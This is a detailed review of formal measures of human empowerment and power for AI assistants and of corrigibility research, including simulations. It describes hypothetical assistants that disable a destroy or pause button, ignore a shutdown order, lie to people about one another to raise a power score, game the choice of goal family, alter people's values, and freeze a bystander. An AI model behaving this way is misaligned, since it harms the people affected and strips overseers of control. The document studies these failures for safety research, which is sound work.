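An assistant that values people's power will usually let them pause it but not destroy it. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the assistant can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Enabling either button adds to the person's power, because they might want to pause or destroy the assistant. But the person loses the assistant's help temporarily if they pause it and permanently if they destroy it.

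In the numerical example, the person's effective number of goals, 2^I, is 100 with the assistant's help and 90 without it, and each working button adds one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant enables the pause button if it expects the person to pause it at fewer than about 1 step in 11. If it expects to spend 1% of steps paused, it enables the destroy button only if the chance of the person pressing that button is below about 1 in 1,200 per step.

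The assistant may also disable the pause button if the person depends heavily on its help. At the same 1% rate of pausing, it does so if the person could attain fewer than about 50 goals alone.

The 2026 paper describes these quantities as bits, but its calculation treats them as effective numbers of goals, as the 2025 paper did explicitly. If they were bits, each button would double the number of attainable goals instead of adding one. With the aversion parameters at 1, the assistant would leave the pause button on if the probability of pausing were below 1/(γ_r(2ᵈ − 1)), where d is the number of bits its help is worth. This threshold is 34% for 2 bits, 6.7% for 4 and 0.1% for 10. In both calculations, a more helpful assistant tolerates a lower probability of pausing.

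Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases people's power as measured by the formula. But the formula is a poor guide if people want to destroy the assistant because they think its model is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to choices that reduce the person's own options. The 2025 paper considers a pill that puts someone into a permanent coma. For a person with 100 effective goals, the assistant would provide the pill only if the chance of their taking it were below about one in a million per step. Most people would approve of that limit. But if a decision such as having a child permanently halved the number of attainable goals, the formula would set a limit of about one in 10,000 per step. Someone who seriously wanted a child would be much more likely than that to choose to have one, so the assistant would withhold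 the option.

### What a high capability guarantees

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that individual power and the information measures form a chain (their Theorem 4.1):

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

B is measured in bits and depends only on individual power and the number of goals, N. It comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain someone can be if they usually guess correctly.

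An observer could watch what happens and guess that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. This observer is right at least as often as the person succeeds. The average success rate is at least 2^I/N, because raising a capability to a power of 1 or more cannot increase it, so the observer's error rate, e, is at most 1 − 2^I/N.

To remove the remaining uncertainty, the observer would need to know whether the guess was right, which takes at most h(e) bits, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the guess was wrong, there are N − 1 other goals, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Subtracting both from the initial uncertainty gives

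B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

with e at its upper limit. If I is so low that this limit exceeds the error rate of random guessing, B is zero.

In the earlier two-goal example, revelation is 0.9 bits with or without the swap. But B is 0.53 bits for the working interface (with ζ = 1 and no discounting) and zero for the swapped one.

The other two inequalities follow from the earlier split of capacity into revelation, goal-blind influence and capacity margin, none of which can be negative.

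The chain holds in one direction only. If people can reliably attain many different goals, events must reveal a lot about their goals, and their actions must have a lot of influence. The reverse doesn't follow, since the toggle board has high empowerment but no revelation, and the swapped buttons have high revelation but no success. An assistant that raises empowerment or revelation may therefore not help the person at all, whereas high individual power rules out both failures for the goals in the family.

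B is only a lower limit on revelation, so maximising individual power does not always maximise revelation. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments, B averaged 0.274 bits, a little over half the average revelation. The state with the highest B also had the highest revelation in 41.8% of environments, and on average it ranked at the 96.4th percentile for revelation.

The proof assumes that the goals are equally likely, that the person attains at most one of them in any course of events, and that the person has attained none at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state belong to a goal, because it conflicts with the last assumption.

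### Who chooses the goal family

Individual power solves the problem of trivial choices only if the goal family excludes trivial outcomes. If every distinct state is a possible goal, the hospital patient who chooses among 1,024 wallpapers still has 10 bits, while one who chooses between two treatments has 1 bit. If only treatment outcomes are goals, the first patient has 0 bits and the second has 1.

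An appendix to the 2026 paper suggests making every state a goal, because any other list could contain mistakes or invite manipulation. Where different paths can lead to the same state, it treats every possible continuation of events as a goal. With these goals and almost no discounting, the toggle policy scores 9.19 bits and the assistance policy 4.81 on the toggle board with four rooms, seven toggles and three steps. The measure therefore favors the toggle policy again, which is the failure it was meant to repair.

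With a shorter list, the designer has to decide how finely to divide the goals, and the scores depend on that decision. Suppose the possible goals are a cure, a comfortable life, light wallpaper and dark wallpaper. The patient can attain three of these whether they choose the treatment or the wallpaper, because one goal of the other kind is met anyway. Either choice therefore scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the designer splits "light wallpaper" into green and blue, choosing the wallpaper scores 2 bits, while choosing the treatment still scores 1.58.

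Weighting the goals could correct this, but it would violate the axiom that it doesn't matter which goal each capability belongs to. With 1,024 wallpaper goals and two treatment goals, each treatment goal would need a weight of more than 1,023 for the treatment choice to win. Heitzig and Potham do suggest that the assistant could weight goals by how likely the person is to have them and update the weights as it learns. The assistant would then be partly inferring the person's goals.

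They expect designers to derive goal families from what large language models have learned about people's goals in general. That would require less information about each individual, but it would disadvantage people with unusual goals. A goal that is missing from the family adds nothing to the score, so the assistant could make it impossible for a tiny gain on other goals.

An assistant that can influence its own goal family has an easier way to raise its score. Splitting each attainable goal into 16 variants would add 4 bits without changing anything in the person's life. Deleting goals that the person cannot attain would not raise the score, because they already contribute zero. Heitzig and Potham warn that the way an assistant's world model is trained could produce such "convenient" goal sets. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that an assistant can game the choice of family, and in November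 2026 they announced a companion manuscript on the problem and an architectural repair. A designer could fix the family in advance and keep it out of the assistant's reach, but any mistakes in it would then remain.

### Errors about people, and a reason to mislead them

Every capability the assistant calculates depends on its model of how people behave. In the menu example, if the assistant thinks β is 4 when it is really 3, it offers 54 options instead of 19 and calculates that the person has 3.80 bits. The person actually has 2.03 bits and chooses correctly 27% of the time, compared with 53% if offered 19 options.

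Overestimating people's abilities raises the score, so training for high scores could favour models that overestimate them. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking". Overestimation also weakens the protection against scrambled controls. If the model wrongly predicts that the wheelchair user will notice the swapped buttons and adapt, both capabilities look high and the assistant has no reason to repair the wiring. The theorem of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues has the same limit, since it applies to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

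An accurate model can cause a different problem, because people's beliefs affect what they attain. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect. These are their chances of success:

| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 75% | 75% |
| First defects, second cooperates | 100% | 33% |
| First cooperates, second defects | 33% | 100% |
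| Both defect | 17% | 17% |

Each person does best by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. If both predict each other correctly, one defects and the other cooperates. If the assistant convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a 75% chance.

With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, correct beliefs give P = −log₂(1 + 9) = −3.32 bits. False beliefs give P = −log₂(2 × 16/9) = −1.83 bits, so the assistant gains 1.49 bits by deceiving both people. The deception raises the average chance of success from 67% to 75%, but it lowers the chance for the person who would have defected from 100% to 75%.

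The assistant therefore has a reason to be open about its own behaviour and to lie about other people's. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising it for any gap between what people believe about one another and what its model predicts they will do. The designer would have to choose the size of the penalty, which in this example would need to outweigh 1.49 bits.

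## Proposed repair: test whether outcomes follow the principal's values

Heitzig and Potham's assistant needs a list of the goals people might have. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead measures the principal's power as how much better things turn out, judged by the principal's own values, than they would if the principal had acted on different values.

The measure comes from *CAST* (2024), a series of essays whose title stands for "Corrigibility as Singular Target". Harms argues in both the series and the later paper with Potham that corrigibility should be an assistant's only overriding aim. Harms designed the measure to express that aim mathematically, but warned at the time that it was almost certainly wrong, and withdrew it in 2025 after finding that it can reward an assistant for ruining the world.

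### The definition

Harms defines the principal's power in an environment x as

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is everything that shapes the principal's values and actions, including the assistant's policy.
- v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn independently from a fixed distribution Q. Each gives every possible outcome a number, for example between −100 and 100.
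- a is an action drawn from P(A | x, v), the assistant's model of what a principal with values v would do. Likewise, a′ is drawn from P(A | x, v′).
- d is an outcome drawn from P(D | x, v′, a), and d′ is drawn from P(D | x, v′, a′). D, the "domain", is the part of the world over which the designer wants to measure power.

Both outcomes are scored by v, but only the action a comes from someone who holds v. Averaging over v′ alone, with v fixed, gives the "local power" of a principal with values v.

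For example, a wheelchair might have one button for the kitchen and one for the garden. The principal's values are equally likely to be 100 for the kitchen and −100 for the garden, or the reverse. The principal always presses the button for the place they want, and the chair always goes there.

| v favours | v′ favours | Outcome d | Outcome d′ | v(d) − v(d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Kitchen | Kitchen | Kitchen | 0 |
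| Kitchen | Garden | Kitchen | Garden | 200 |
| Garden | Kitchen | Garden | Kitchen | 200 |
| Garden | Garden | Garden | Garden | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so power is 100.

Harms's example shows why d depends on v′ even though the action a came from v. Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time, and the average value of her dinner is 44.5. If she had acted on random values, each dish would have been equally likely and the average would have been 13.3. Her local power is the difference, 31.2. With perfect servants it would be 56.7.

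Now suppose the servants ignore her orders and read her favourite dish from her body language. She always gets pizza, but in the formula the servants respond to v′ in both terms, so the terms cancel and her power is zero. Harms wanted this result, because power should come from what the principal chooses to do. It also means an assistant earns nothing by fetching water for a patient who is too ill to ask.

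### Comparison with channel capacity

In the wheelchair example, Harms's measure distinguishes between an obedient chair, a random user and a swapped pair of buttons, although capacity is the same for all three.

| Case | Capacity | Harms's power |
|---|---|---|
| The principal presses the button they want and the chair obeys | 1 bit | 100 |
| The principal chooses a button by flipping a coin | 1 bit | 0 |
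| Someone has swapped the buttons and the principal has not noticed | 1 bit | −100 |
| An assistant presses the right button whenever asked | 1 bit | 100 |
| An assistant takes the principal to the right room and ignores the buttons | 0 bits | 0 |

The coin flip scores zero for any Q, because replacing v with v′ changes nothing when the action does not depend on values. A hand tremor also adds nothing to the score, however much a device magnifies it. Someone who presses the right button 90% of the time has an intermediate power of 80.

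As with individual power, the penalty for swapped buttons disappears if the assistant wrongly expects the principal to notice the swap and adapt. The size of the penalty also depends on Q. If Q gives one set of values a probability of 99%, the swapped chair scores about −4 and the working chair about 4, so the assistant has little reason to repair the wiring.

Under some distributions, trivial choices still score higher than important ones. Suppose Q draws the value of each option independently and evenly from −100 to 100, as in the dinner example. A principal who always gets their favourite of n options then has a power of 100(n − 1)/(n + 1). A choice between two treatments gives a hospital patient a power of 33.3, while a choice among 1,024 wallpapers gives 99.8, so the assistant prefers to offer the wallpapers.

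Unlike bits, values have an upper limit. If Q gives the treatment more than about three times the weight of the wallpaper, the treatment scores higher however many patterns are added. But somebody has to put that weight into Q. Harms wants Q to favour simple sets of values, and concedes that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A preference for green walls is about as simple as a preference for one treatment over another, so favouring simplicity does not obviously produce the right weights. It also gives little weight to people with complicated values.

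The upper limit also makes the assistant more careful about taking over a person's tools. In the earlier home example, the person can have four direct tools or an assistant that carries out 16 commands. With the same even distribution of values, the tools score 60, and the commands score 88.2 when the assistant works. If nothing the person does matters during a failure, the commands score higher until the failure rate reaches 32%, compared with 50% when capacity is the measure. The threshold never passes 40%, however many commands the assistant offers.

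An assistant that expects to fail 5% of the time would still take over. Like capacity, the formula gives the same score whether an obedient assistant controls the valves or the person can turn them by hand.

### Pizza, whatever the principal values

An assistant that serves whatever the principal asks for could seemingly take a shortcut by getting the principal to ask for something easy. Using the dinner example, a commenter asked Harms why the assistant wouldn't get Alice to order pizza every time, without changing her values, if pizza is the easiest dish to provide.

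Harms answered that the existing formula already rules this out, and added no new term. If the assistant makes everyone say "Pizza, please!", then a and a′ are the same action. In both terms, the principal orders pizza and receives it, so the difference is zero.

The test is strict enough to penalise control that improves Alice's outcomes. With perfect servants, she gets an average value of 70, because she sometimes orders the wrong dish, and her local power is 56.7. If the assistant makes her order pizza, she gets her favourite every time and the average rises to 80, but her local power falls to zero. Her power falls in proportion to the share of orders the assistant dictates, so dictating half of them halves it.

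Harms suspects, but has not proved, that any pressure on the principal's actions that does not come from their values lowers their power. The formula also gives the assistant a reason to help people express themselves, since a principal who can describe what they want in words can steer events more precisely than one who can only choose between two buttons.

### Changing what the principal wants

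The test solves the pizza problem because forced orders no longer depend on Alice's values. If the assistant instead makes her love pizza, her orders still follow her values, so the test does not protect her.

Measuring influence under a person's real habits can reward such changes. If Harms had drawn v and v′ from the principal's actual distribution of values, someone who wanted the kitchen on 99% of days would have a power of only 4. An assistant could raise that to 100 by unsettling the person's preferences until they were equally likely to want either room. Effective empowerment creates the same incentive when it favours indecision.

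Fixing Q in advance removes the incentive, because the score no longer depends on what the principal wants. But this also removes any penalty for changing what the principal wants. Suppose a drug makes a wheelchair user press the correct button every time instead of 90% of the time, but replaces most of what they care about. The drug raises power from 80 to 100, so the assistant would administer it.

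Harms therefore multiplies the gain in power by a second factor:

score(π) = gain(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the assistant's policy and π₀ is a "null policy" of doing nothing. The gain is expected power under π minus expected power under π₀. P(V | π) is the distribution that the assistant's model predicts for the principal's actual values if the assistant follows π. The function sim is 1 when the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. One version is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

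This factor penalizes changing people's values, but the size of the penalty varies. If the principal wants the kitchen with a probability of 99% and the assistant lowers that to 1%, sim is 0.011, so the assistant would do it only if the change multiplied the gain in power by about 90. But if the principal is equally likely to want either room under the assistant's model, making them want the kitchen for certain lowers sim only to one half, and the assistant would do it if the change more than doubled the gain.

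A worse case arises when the principal has a settled preference between two rooms but the assistant does not know which room they prefer. A policy that reverses the preference, whichever it is, leaves the assistant's distribution at 50% for each room, so sim stays at 1 and does not penalize the reversal. The factor compares distributions and does not track how any one person's preference changes. Measures of information fail to detect swapped buttons for the same reason.

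The factor also penalises changes that people would welcome. Harms gives the example of an assistant that talks to the principal about the history of philosophy. If the conversation changes the principal's mind, sim falls, and the assistant might try to make them unlearn what it taught them.

Another commenter pointed out that the assistant could not defend the principal against manipulation by somebody else, since the manipulation would have succeeded under the null policy. Harms agreed, adding that the assistant could not let the principal use a fortress it had built to keep propagandists out, and in the extreme might manipulate the principal in the propagandists' place. A similar problem arises if the principal would have replaced an inactive assistant with a new one that altered their values, because the real assistant would then have a reason to make the same alteration.

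Harms's partial remedy is to imagine the assistant doing nothing for only a moment, such as a minute. The comparison is then with the principal's current values, so building a fortress on request carries almost no penalty. This does not settle which changes of mind count as growth and which as manipulation. The commenter objected that corrigibility was supposed to avoid the need to understand human values, but that the need to define manipulation raised the same difficulty. Harms conceded that the assistant must have at least a rough understanding of the principal's values to avoid disturbing them, but maintained that the designer does not have to supply it beforehand.

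### The principal at different times

An assistant that adds up people's power over time may ignore their latest order. Suppose the principal has a power of 100 at each of ten steps while the assistant runs, and none once it has shut down. At the first step, the principal tells it to shut down. Obeying gives the principal an average power of 10. Disobeying gives an average of 90 if it reduces the principal's power to zero at that step only. Evidence that the principal will still want the assistant off at later steps doesn't change these averages, because the calculation draws the principal's later values from Q.

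Summing over time can also make old orders permanent. If the principal once asked for as many paperclips as possible, the assistant keeps serving the principal's earlier self, even if the principal later withdraws the order many times.

Harms proposed giving most of the weight to the present moment. A commenter replied that an assistant that cares only about Monday's principal might alter itself on Monday so that it never serves Tuesday's principal. Harms thought the formula would recommend this only if Monday's orders implied it, but accepted that some orders could. A request for paperclips, for example, would imply it if almost everyone who would make that request valued nothing but paperclips.

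### The minus sign

The second term of the formula gives a sensible zero point, but it also rewards the assistant for making some outcomes worse. Harms noticed a mild form of this in 2024. Suppose a wheelchair user who prefers the kitchen values it at 100 and the garden at 60, and one who prefers the garden does the reverse. Power is only 100 − 80 = 20, because each user still values the other place at 60.

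The assistant can raise this figure by demolishing whichever place the person did not ask for. A person who gets the place they want still scores the outcome at 100. If they would score being in the wrong place at −100 when the right one has been destroyed, power rises to 100. The person is no better off and can no longer change their mind.

Harms reported a more serious flaw in 2025. It arises when the assistant can infer the principal's values from evidence other than their actions. Such an assistant could follow a rule of ruining everything if the principal's orders match their real values and obeying the orders if they don't.

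In a small version, the place a person wants is worth 100 to them, the other place 0, and ruin −100. The real values are v′ in both terms of the formula. In the second term, the orders also come from v′, so they always match the real values and the assistant always ruins everything. In the first term, the orders come from v, so they match the real values only when v and v′ are the same.

| | Obedient assistant | Assistant that follows the rule |
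|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 100 − 100 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| v and v′ differ | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − (−100) = 200 |
| Power | 50 | 100 |

The formula scores the second assistant higher, even though it behaves well only when people ask for things they do not want. This happens mainly in the calculation's hypothetical cases. Real people usually ask for what they want, so in practice the assistant would be disastrous. Harms adds that it would aim for outcomes that are terrible according to as many sets of values as possible, and that no reader of the 2024 essays seems to have noticed the problem.

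Harms considered two repairs. One is to delete the second term and maximise E[v(d)]. The assistant that follows the destructive rule then scores only slightly lower than the obedient one. With 1,000 equally likely sets of values, the orders match the real values once in 1,000 draws, and the destructive assistant scores 99.8 while the obedient one scores 100. An imperfectly trained assistant might not detect the difference.

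Deleting the term also weakens the answer to the pizza problem. Suppose 90% of the weight in Q goes to people who value pizza at 100 and broccoli at −100, and the rest goes to people with the opposite values. If people order the wrong dish 15% of the time, following their orders scores 70, while making everyone order pizza scores 80. Harms has a related worry that when an order is ambiguous, the assistant would fall back on what most sets of values favour, which includes having more power. It might then accumulate power on the principal's behalf until the ambiguity cleared up.

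The other repair keeps the minus sign but draws a third set of values, v*, and uses it as the principal's real values in the second term, so the orders there no longer always match those values. In the small example, the destructive rule drops to 25 while obedience stays at 50. The incentive to demolish the place that nobody asked for remains, because it depends only on the orders. Harms found neither repair convincing and recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary example.

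### CAST without the formula

Harms still favours corrigibility as a single target. In the 2024 essays, Harms had already advised against training on the formula, which would be impossible to compute for a realistic world, and preferred training on a carefully chosen set of examples. A commenter worried that such a set would mix several incompatible ideas of manipulation. Harms proposed starting with a few familiar tasks, listing what manipulation would look like in each, and training the assistant to be passive everywhere else. Its permissions would then widen gradually.

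In 2025 Harms also became less confident that developers could correct a nearly corrigible assistant step by step. *CAST* had compared corrigibility to the bottom of a basin because an assistant close to it would help its developers find its remaining faults, which would bring it closer still. But two assistants that behave almost alike may need very different internal designs, so the next improvement could require building a new system. Harms also now expects visible faults to disappear long before hidden ones, which would leave developers with nothing they can see to correct. Jeremy Gillen's arguments changed Harms's mind on both points. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Gillen doubts that attempting CAST would make a superintelligent assistant behave better on an early try.

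Details of the target are still changing. In 2024, Harms thought that an assistant whose principal had died should leave a note, finish any order in progress and shut down. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (2026), Harms now prefers that the assistant stop acting but keep listening, so that people can correct it more easily if it is wrong about the death.

Potham and Harms propose a research programme with four phases. Developers would first try several ways of training language models only to be corrigible. They would then repeat the successful ones on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to see whether corrigibility persists as capability grows. In the third phase, the principal would give a model detailed instructions for dealing with other people and later give an order that conflicts with those instructions, to test whether the model follows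 the new order. In the last phase, developers would look for deception, attempts to escape, and a gradual loss of control by the principal.

One proposed training method rewards simulated assistants for scoring high on a formal measure of corrigibility, for which the paper cites Harms's formula. The 2025 flaw counts directly against that method. The other methods, such as training on example conversations and on human feedback, do not need the formula. In the examples, Potham and Harms replace "corrigible" with an invented word, "anapartistic", because language models associate "corrigibility" with general ethical reasoning. In one example, the principal orders the assistant to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the assistant gives the usable cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms class this as a failure because the assistant was pursuing something other than the principal's control.

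No test of CAST appears to have been published as of late 2026. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no experiments, benchmarks or training runs had followed the proposal. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* reports tests in grid worlds and with prompted language models, but of a different method, which alters an existing goal so that the assistant gains nothing by preventing changes to that goal. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) calls Hudson's work perhaps the clearest advance in a year without huge leaps.

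Harms now manages a fund for such work, and in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026) describes the field as at a very early stage. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026) lists eight grants totalling $132,000. Ian Kahn received $35,000 to build a benchmark of corrigible behaviour and train open-weight models on CAST, and Ben Saudek received $3,000 for a smaller training experiment. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu received $20,000 to attempt a new mathematical definition and check their proofs by computer. Grantees had to begin work in 2026 but did not have to expect results before 2027, according to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026).

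## Simulations: what assistants trained on empowerment did

Researchers have trained assistants on empowerment in simulated worlds since 2020, and several of these assistants helped a simulated person more than the alternatives did. Most experiments measured task success, meaning how often or how quickly the person succeeded, or how much they achieved. Task success can reveal when an assistant inflates a person's influence instead of helping, but only if the simulated world makes this possible. For example, the world might contain useless things for the person to control, let the assistant rearrange the controls, or include a chance that the assistant breaks down.

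### Freeing a trapped person

Du and colleagues began with a grid on which a simulated person tries to walk to a goal. Blocks too heavy for the person to move stand in the way, but the assistant can move them. The assistant is given the positions of the person and the blocks, but not of the goal. To calculate empowerment, it samples 1,000 possible runs, counts the different final arrangements of person and blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count.

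The main comparison was with an assistant that inferred the person's goal. It gave each candidate goal a probability, which it updated after each of the person's actions. The candidates were either every cell or only two cells, and in some trials the two did not include the true goal. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and the person hemmed in at either the centre or a corner of the grid. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

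| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: steps | Corner: success | Corner: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, goal included | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, goal missing | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
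| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |

The step counts are averages over successful trials, so the 2.27 figure excludes the half of trials in which the person never arrived. When given a short, correct list of goals, goal inference succeeded as often as empowerment and was faster.

Goal inference failed when the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and moved a block on top of it. The simulated person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no more evidence, so the two stayed stuck until time ran out. A real person would probably point or complain. The 50% success rate is therefore due partly to the simulated person's passivity and partly to a weakness of goal inference.

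Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment would fix these failures. A block next to the person limits where they can go, so the assistant would move it even without knowing the goal was underneath. The variance proxy, which rewards widely spread final positions, was less reliable and sometimes led the assistant to block the goal.

The experiment could detect an assistant that got in the person's way, but it did not test for inflated influence. The person could only walk, and any cell they could reach might be the goal, so more influence nearly always meant a better chance of success. The grid had no equivalent of the toggle board, and the assistant could not change what the person's steps did.

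Myers and colleagues later made the grid harder by adding blocks. They also replaced sampling with a method that learns effective empowerment, the influence of the person's actual behaviour, from experience. It works as follows:

- One neural network receives the current state and the actions of both the person and the assistant. A second receives the same information without the person's action.
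- Training teaches each network to pick out, from a batch of states, the one that actually came later.
- If the person's action matters, the first network gives the true later state a higher score than the second does. The difference estimates the logarithm of how much more likely the action made that state.
- The assistant receives this difference as its reward. Training alternates between improving the networks and improving the assistant.

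With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but ended at a similar level of reward. With more blocks, the new method did much better than the older one, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The new method also needed to look ahead, since a version that considered only influence at the present step did far worse. These results concern how well the two methods estimate influence in a crowded grid. The person still only walked to a goal, so the results don't show what happens when more influence doesn't bring more success.

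### Cooking and coding

Overcooked is a video game in which players prepare dishes together in a shared kitchen. In Myers and colleagues' experiments, a program trained to imitate human players played the person's role, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
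|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |

The comparison with reward inference makes the new method look better than it was, because reward inference scored lower than random actions in two of the kitchens. Compared with random actions, the new method earned 32% more in Cramped Room, 21% more in Asymmetric Advantages and 40% more in Coordination Ring. The table doesn't include an assistant trained on the game's own reward, so an assistant that spent some of its effort on pointless influence could still have come first.

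In Cramped Room, Du and colleagues' method earned only 7% of what random actions did. Myers and colleagues attribute such results to the method being difficult to apply to complex environments. Another possible explanation is that the assistant scored high on influence in ways that did not help with the cooking, since variance includes any spread of outcomes, whatever the cause. The rewards alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Recording each assistant's influence score would help, because inflation would appear as a high score with a low reward.

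Overcooked offers players some useless influence. Leaving an onion on one counter instead of another, for example, produces a distinguishable state. But the simulated person had learned to cook, and effective empowerment gives the assistant little reason to supply options that the person ignores. A simulated person who moved things around when idle would have been a harder test.

In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that it was following the person's lead to increase the effect of the person's action. That may be good teamwork, but filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner. The behaviour is difficult to interpret because the assistant had a reason to follow the person whether or not doing so helped.

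Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant might exploit the measure if it could restrict what it observes. They did not test this, because the assistant and the person both saw the full state in their experiments.

In Ellis and colleagues' simulations, the assistant suggested code to a programmer simulated by a language model, Gemma-3-27B. At each turn, the programmer accepted or rejected the suggestion and wrote some code, or declared the program finished. The score was the share of problems from the LiveCodeBench collection that the programmer solved at the first attempt. Training an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B for empowerment more than doubled this share compared with the strongest alternative. On the difficult problems, empowerment training raised the success rate by an average of 192% compared with standard fine-tuning on examples.

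This assistant had little opportunity to inflate the programmer's influence. It learned to reproduce code that people had already written, and the empowerment estimate determined only where each suggestion should stop. It never experimented with ways to raise that estimate during training, so it could not discover that adding hundreds of pointless settings gives a programmer more choices. The result is evidence that stopping before an unpredictable choice is useful, but it is much weaker evidence about an assistant that is free to seek any way to increase empowerment.

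### Bystanders

A person can also gain influence at somebody else's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a bystander to the grid. The user and the bystander each plan a path to their own goal, earn a point when they reach it and then receive a new one. The assistant learns by trial and error to raise the user's empowerment, and the bystander is not part of its reward. A bystander counts as disempowered if their total empowerment over the episode is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

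In one hand-designed layout, the assistant pushed a box aside to free the user, which blocked the hallway the bystander needed. The user would have gained as much if the assistant had stepped out of the way without moving the box. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no reason to. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

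In another version, the assistant had no body, could move any box, and could freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to freeze the bystander more often as training went on, and more freezing was associated with more empowerment for the user and less for the bystander. Nobody had rewarded it for interfering with the bystander. The user presumably gained because a frozen bystander was less likely to get in the way.

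A theorem gives conditions that guarantee such harm. Suppose that, compared with the reference assistant, the trained one makes the equivalent of three extra moves that help the user but lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits each, or at least 0.6 bits in total. If everything else it does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by less than 0.6 bits, the bystander must end up with less empowerment than with the reference assistant.

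Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid to find out how common the problem was. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of them, depending on the conditions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues correctly quote this range, but the abstract of Yang and colleagues' paper gives 27% to 96% because it includes assistants that inferred the user's goal, which disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96% of layouts. Assistants that ignored the bystander therefore disempowered them at least as often when pursuing the user's goal as when pursuing the user's empowerment.

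These percentages apply to the test layouts, not to ordinary life. The generator searched for layouts where boxes could trap the user, placed boxes beside the user, and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander had freedom to lose and the assistant had to move boxes to help the user. In a separate set of 110 layouts, all based on the same narrow hallway, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there.

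One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 hallway layouts where the bystander had lost power, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer than with an assistant that served only the user. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander can do, which would be difficult in a crowd.

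The estimate of empowerment was crude: it varied a person's first move, treated all later moves by everyone as random, and counted only where the person ended up. The person actually follows a planned path, so a lower estimate does not necessarily mean that they reach fewer goals. The rewards in the hallway layouts are therefore useful supporting evidence. Unlike the single-person experiments, this one could detect influence taken from somebody else, but it could not detect useless influence for the user, because the estimate covered only position.

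### High scores without success

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures without training an assistant. In their random environments, empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best state 57.8% of the time. In each of the 50,000 states, the person had eight possible actions, each with randomly drawn probabilities of leading to each of five outcomes.

The two measures' rankings of all 50 states in an environment had an average Kendall correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.86 in smaller environments with four actions and three outcomes, and 0.70 in larger ones with twelve actions and eight outcomes. Real environments are far larger, so the measures may agree less there.

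The set-up favours agreement because every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that adding useless outcomes could reduce the agreement to zero.

Adding one state to each environment would be enough to ensure that empowerment and revelation are never highest in the same state. Suppose the new state has eight actions, each of which always leads to a different outcome that nobody wants. Its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while no original state can exceed log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the useless state would always have the highest empowerment. Its revelation is zero, because the person has no reason to act differently for different goals.

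Similar high scores have occurred in more realistic settings. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) measured how much influence language models have when they browse websites or use software tools, in order to judge an agent's general ability without writing a test for every task. This influence is the AI's own, not a person's, and nobody trained the models to increase it.

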